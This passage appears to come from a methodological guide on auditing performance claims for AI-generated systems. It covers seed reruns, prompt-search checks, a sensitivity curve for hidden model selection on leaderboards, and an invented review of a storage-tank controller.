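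If run records survive, the reviewer can use the method of *ReproBridge* (2026) to trace each reported value back to its output file, its run record and the script that produced it. One of the five violations in the paper's audit is choosing which outcome to report after seeing the values.

An audit can be wrong even when good records exist. In the audits by Luo and colleagues, the language model caught 32% of the cases of selective reporting from the paper alone and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean projects. With logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. If half of all projects reported selectively, a flag based on the full records would be right about 71% of the time, which justifies asking the developer more questions but doesn't prove selective reporting.

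### Rerunning the search

The reviewer can check for a lucky seed by repeating the final search with the published configuration, the same budget and new seeds. If the reported run was an ordinary one, its score should look like a random draw from the same distribution. The chance of an ordinary run ranking as high as the reported one is

(1 + number of reruns that score at least as high) / (1 + number of reruns)

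With 19 reruns, a reported score above all of them gives 1/20, or 5%.

The test detects large searches well but often misses small ones. If the developer kept the best of 40 seeds, that seed's score will beat all 19 reruns with probability 40/59, or 68%. For the best of five seeds, the probability is only 5/24, or 21%. Using 99 reruns and checking whether the score ranks in the top five raises these figures to 82% and 22%, so extra computing hardly helps detect the small search. A middling rank is therefore weak evidence that the developer tried only one seed.

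The reruns need the same generator, which may no longer exist. Luo and colleagues had to replace the code-writing model in one of their two systems because its provider had deprecated it. Reruns with a different model would show whether the method still works, but a lower score would be weak evidence about the original seed.

New seeds can't reveal a search over prompts, because every rerun uses the winning prompt. To check for such a search, someone who hasn't seen any scores writes perhaps 20 reasonable prompts from the specification. The reviewer publishes the list, runs the full search with each prompt, or with a random sample if the list is long, and compares the resulting scores with the reported one. If the reported score is higher than all of them, the result depends on the wording. The developer may have picked the wording by its scores, or may just be better at writing prompts.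 If the developer's prompt still scores higher on new test cases, luck doesn't explain the difference, though an exploit of the verifier still might.

A single rerun can easily mislead. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) compared rules for choosing one of 64 configurations for image classifiers that must work in a setting absent from their training data, such as a new camera location or car model. The standard rule chose the configuration with the best validation score across the familiar settings. The alternative shortlisted the 16 best by that score, then chose the one that performed well and evenly when each familiar setting was held out in turn. Zaveri designed this rule on two datasets and froze it before testing it on two others.

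The new datasets had 14 test settings, and Zaveri trained each rule's choices with the same five seeds. On average, the new rule gained 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. In 11 of the 14 settings, which rule won depended on the seed. A variant that subtracted a penalty for lower validation scores made a different choice from the standard rule in 12 settings, and the winner depended on the seed in 10 of them.

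If two configurations were equally good, all five seeds would favor the same one only one time in 16. We'd then expect the winner to change with the seed in about 11 of 12 settings and 13 of 14, close to what Zaveri found. Anyone who had trained each choice once could have declared either rule the winner in most settings, depending on the seed. In one car model, the new rule lost by 4.3 points on average but still won with one of the five seeds.

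The spread also shows how many reruns a comparison needs. A typical configuration's accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of 2.3 points on one dataset and 1.2 on the other. If the noise in the two choices is independent, five pairs of runs measure the difference with a standard error of 1.4 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second. It takes 20 pairs to halve those errors.

The reviewer should write down the rerun plan before starting, as Zaveri did. A reviewer who tries several tests and reports the one that makes the developer look worst has also selected on results.

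### How much hidden selection the claim could survive

Sometimes reruns are impossible, because the company won't share the generator or the verifier. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, offer a calculation for this case. It needs the published margin over a competitor and the two models' results on each test question. They call the output a sensitivity curve. For each assumed minimum correlation between the hidden variants' scores, it gives the largest number of variants at which the margin still counts as evidence. The calculation goes like this:

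1. Divide the published margin by its standard error to get z.
2. Assume that none of the developer's variants is truly better than the competitor. The worst case is that all of them are exactly as good, since a weaker variant is less likely to win by luck.
3. Choose a minimum correlation w between the scores of any two variants, and estimate the correlation b between the submitted model's score and the competitor's from their public results.
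4. Calculate the correlation between the margins of any two variants, r = 1 − (1 − w)/(2(1 − b)). Even variants with unrelated scores have correlated margins, because each margin subtracts the same competitor's score.
5. Calculate the probability that the best of k variants would show a margin of at least z by luck.
6. Find the largest k for which this probability is at most 5%, then repeat for other values of w.

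The probability in step 5 is the average, over a standard normal variable H, of

1 − Φ((z − √r·H)/√(1 − r))^k

H is the luck that all the margins share, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Once H is fixed, the remaining luck is independent across variants, so the kth power is the chance that all k margins stay below z.

The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard publicly ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Yang and Chen examined the claim that its top model was better than the nearest rival from another provider. The z-score for this claim was 2.61.

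| Assumed minimum correlation | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants the claim survives | 13 | 17 | 30 | 165 |
| The same, with an allowance for errors in b and the standard error | 7 | 8 | 11 | 30 |

The second row is more conservative because selection may also have favored a variant with a misleading estimate of b or the standard error. At a correlation of 0.56, the claim survives five hidden variants in both rows but does not survive 20 in either.

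Testing similar variants gives a developer less chance of a lucky score than testing independent ones. Singh and colleagues traced 27 variants to Meta. With b at 0.5, that many variants need the same threshold as about 19 independent ones if their minimum correlation is 0.42, and as about five if it is 0.86. The curve uses the minimum because an average can hide one unusual variant, and that variant gives the developer an extra chance of a lucky score.

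The correlation must also be calculated for the score that decides the ranking. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model and found a median correlation of 0.89 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks. The median was only 0.46 for the equally weighted average of the two benchmarks, because the smaller benchmark supplied about 91% of the sampling noise and the variants agreed less on it. The figure rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions. A reviewer's verdict can therefore depend heavily on which correlation they borrow from another project.

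On most of the leaderboard, hidden selection made no difference. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model beat the next-ranked one from another provider, and 391 lacked statistical support before any correction. The median z was 0.17, below the 1.645 needed to pass an uncorrected test. Those 391 rankings may still be right, but neighboring models have similar scores, and the margins were too small to tell which was better. The claims also overlap, so they aren't separate findings.

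Of the three claims that passed, the third-ranked model's claim was no longer supported once Yang and Chen allowed for three variants. The second-ranked model's claim was still supported after a correction for 27 variants that makes no assumption about correlation, although the curve didn't apply because the two models were too similar. The top model's claim depends on a correlation that nobody outside the provider can measure.

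The guarantee applies only if the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any scores, so it doesn't cover adaptive tuning. It also gives no estimate of how many variants the developer tried. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the set, but note that a declared number doesn't verify the record.

If a developer tuned by hand, the curve can still be used to reject a claim. A claim that fails the threshold for a fixed set of 20 variants also fails if the developer adapted each variant to earlier scores, because adaptive tuning can only raise the worst-case threshold. If a claim passes, adaptation may still account for its margin over the threshold.

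### Reviewing the storage tank

In this invented review, the company reports that its new controller was the best of 100 candidates and passed 97 of 100 simulated days, six more than its current controller. The developer kept no log and remembers trying "about a dozen prompts".

The code history contains 11 prompts, but the language model's provider billed the company for about 2,100 controllers, and the final run accounts for only 100 of them. The other 2,000 would make 40 trials at 50 controllers per trial, or 200 trials at ten per trial.

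At first the company refuses to share its simulator, so the reviewer has only the margin. The standard error is 2.5 points, so z is 2.4. With b at 0.5 and a minimum correlation of 0.7, Yang and Chen's threshold is already 2.55 for 27 variants, so the margin fails for a search of 40. If the minimum correlation is 0.9, the threshold is 2.37 even for 100 variants, so the margin passes. Nobody measured the correlation, and the developer tuned adaptively, so the reviewer can't accept the margin as evidence of an improvement.

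The company then provides the simulator. The new controller passes 96% of 1,000 new days and the current one passes 90%. This rules out luck as the main explanation, so the reviewer no longer needs the curve. The reviewer then repeats the best-of-100 search 19 times with new seeds. Eleven of the reruns score 97 or more, so the reported run ranks in the middle and shows no sign of a lucky seed.

Of 20 searches, each using a different prompt written by a colleague, 18 end with scores between 88 and 93 and two reach 97. The reviewer plots the pressure for the two controllers that scored 97 and for the company's controller, and all three vent late. The reviewer would never have found this by rerunning the company's prompt, but comparing prompts shows where to look. Someone then times the valve and finds a two-second delay. When the reviewer adds the delay to the simulator, the company's controller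 passes only 61% of days.

### What the reviewer can conclude

A claim is supported if it holds under every plausible amount of hidden selection. A claim about the real world must also pass a check that does not rely on the verifier. A claim is unsupported if the evidence is too weak even under assumptions that favor the developer. It is undetermined if the answer depends on something nobody has established, such as the correlation between variants.

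A missing log doesn't by itself make a claim unsupported. *Position* proposes separate ratings for logs that are inconsistent with a paper, inconclusive or unavailable. In *ReproBridge*, an uncertain audit finding doesn't invalidate a result. That is reasonable for scoring reproductions of published research, but a company shouldn't connect a controller to a pressurized tank based on an undetermined claim.

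The reviewer reaches a separate conclusion on each part of the tank report:

| Claim | Conclusion | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller passes about 97% of days in the company's simulator | Supported by 1,000 new days | A bug in the scoring code, or a much lower score on another large set of days |
| The whole search covered 100 candidates | Unsupported, because the bill shows about 2,000 more | Job records showing that the other candidates belonged to a different project or never reached the verifier |
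| The developer chose the prompt for its scores | Undetermined, because the bill shows how much the generator wrote but not why the prompt stayed | Dated drafts or messages that give the reason |
| The controller keeps the real tank within its limits | Unsupported, and the corrected simulator gives evidence against it | A fault in the valve measurement, followed by a pass in a simulator with the right delay and supervised days on the real tank |
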